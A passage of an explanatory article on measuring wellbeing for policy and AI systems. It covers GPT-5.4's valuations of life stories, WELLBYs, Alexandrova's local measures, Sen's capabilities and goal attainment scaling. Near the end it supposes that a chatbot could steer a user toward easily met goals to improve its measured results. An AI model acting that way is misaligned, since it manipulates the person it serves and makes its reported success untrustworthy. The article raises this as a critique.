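GPT-5.4's valuations were less accurate. The researchers calculated how much a chooser values extra years by dividing the effect of a longer life on their choices by the effect of income. When GPT-5.4 chose without reasoning first, its choices implied a value for longevity about 45 per cent higher than people's and a value for avoiding hardship at work about 30 per cent lower, though these gaps could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it matched more of people's choices but overvalued longevity by about 130 per cent. These valuations are too inaccurate for setting the price of a public service, but they could help researchers decide which questions to ask people.

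Agreement with people's choices shows that a model can often forecast what a typical American will say about stories like these, but not that the chosen life is better. People and the model may share a bias, and Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish shared biases from real preferences. For example, healthy people often expect disability to make life worse than disabled people report. A model trained on healthy people's writing would agree with them and make the same mistake.

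Agreement with the majority is also weak evidence about any one person. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 people's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and in another test added their answers to eight attitude questions. Neither set of details meaningfully improved its accuracy.

Still, life stories can include things that affect a life without affecting how it feels, which happiness scores miss. Someone who reads the deceived wife's story knows about the affair, though she doesn't, and can decide whether it matters. But a woman deciding whether to leave her boyfriend doesn't have two finished stories to compare. Somebody would first have to predict how each life would go, and models did this badly in the Fragile Families Challenge and similar contests.

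### Who decides what counts

Some economists think life satisfaction scores are already good enough for public decisions, since officials have to compare services somehow and these scores at least come from the people affected. They count benefits in WELLBYs, each of which is a one-point gain in life satisfaction for one person for one year. The British Treasury values a WELLBY at between £10,000 and £16,000, so a counselling service that produces 400 of them is worth between £4 million and £6.4 million. If the service costs £3 million, it is worth funding at any value in that range, but if it costs £5 million, the decision depends on which value officials use.

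The WELLBY is less convincing when some of the options save lives. Suppose one programme gives someone ten more years of life at a satisfaction of 6, and another produces 50 WELLBYs by making people happier. If a life at 0 is as good as no life, the extra years are worth 60 WELLBYs and the first programme is better. If a life at 2 is as good as no life, they are worth 40 and the second is better. Satisfaction surveys cannot determine which score is equivalent to no life. The Wellbeing Research Centre, which supports the use of wellbeing data in policy, still lists whether wellbeing should be a policy objective as one of its research questions.

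Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, doubts that one measure of wellbeing can suit every purpose. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), she argues that what counts as doing well depends on who is asking, about whom and why. On her account, young children do well if they both develop the abilities they will need later and engage with the world as children do, with curiosity and emotional security. A life satisfaction question would capture little of this. She and Mark Fabian later worked with the poverty charity Turn2us, and with people who had lived in financial hardship, to describe what thriving means in that situation.

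On this view, a questionnaire for couples with a new baby should differ from one for retired couples, and a chatbot shouldn't apply the same standard to both. But local measures can't be added together. A finance ministry choosing between funding nurseries and help with debt would have a good measure of each but no way to compare them, which is the problem the WELLBY solves. A common unit therefore seems better for dividing a budget, though local measures seem better for improving a service.

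The economist Amartya Sen's deeper objection to relying on feelings is that people adapt to deprivation. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, against 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen thought the widows were probably no healthier, but had learned not to see their own health as worth complaining about. He proposed judging lives by capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. For example, a person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but has the option of eating.

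For relationships, a capability measure would record whether someone could leave if she wanted to, including whether she has her own money and somewhere to go. A woman with neither may sincerely say that she is content, but Sen's approach would still count her situation as a problem. These facts are also easier to check than a satisfaction rating. But someone has to decide which capabilities matter. Sen declined to fix a list and left the choice to public debate, whereas the philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten. Capabilities also don't show how well someone's life is going, since a woman who could leave at any time may still be miserable.

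The remaining option is to let people set their own goals for a system. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman devised a method for this, goal attainment scaling, in 1968 to evaluate mental health services. Each person describes in advance the result they expect, and what would be better or worse. The woman might write that she expects one serious quarrel a month by the summer, that none would be better than expected, and that one a week would be worse. She doesn't need a shared scale, and because she set the standard beforehand, a chatbot can't improve her result by persuading her to expect less.

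She can still set the wrong goal. If her goal is fewer quarrels, she could meet it by giving in each time, and someone used to being treated badly may ask for very little, as Sen worried. A chatbot that helps her choose a goal can steer her towards one that is easy to meet. Her boyfriend's goals may also differ from hers. He may want the quarrels to continue until they have settled whether to have children, and a system that works only for her would count his silence as progress.
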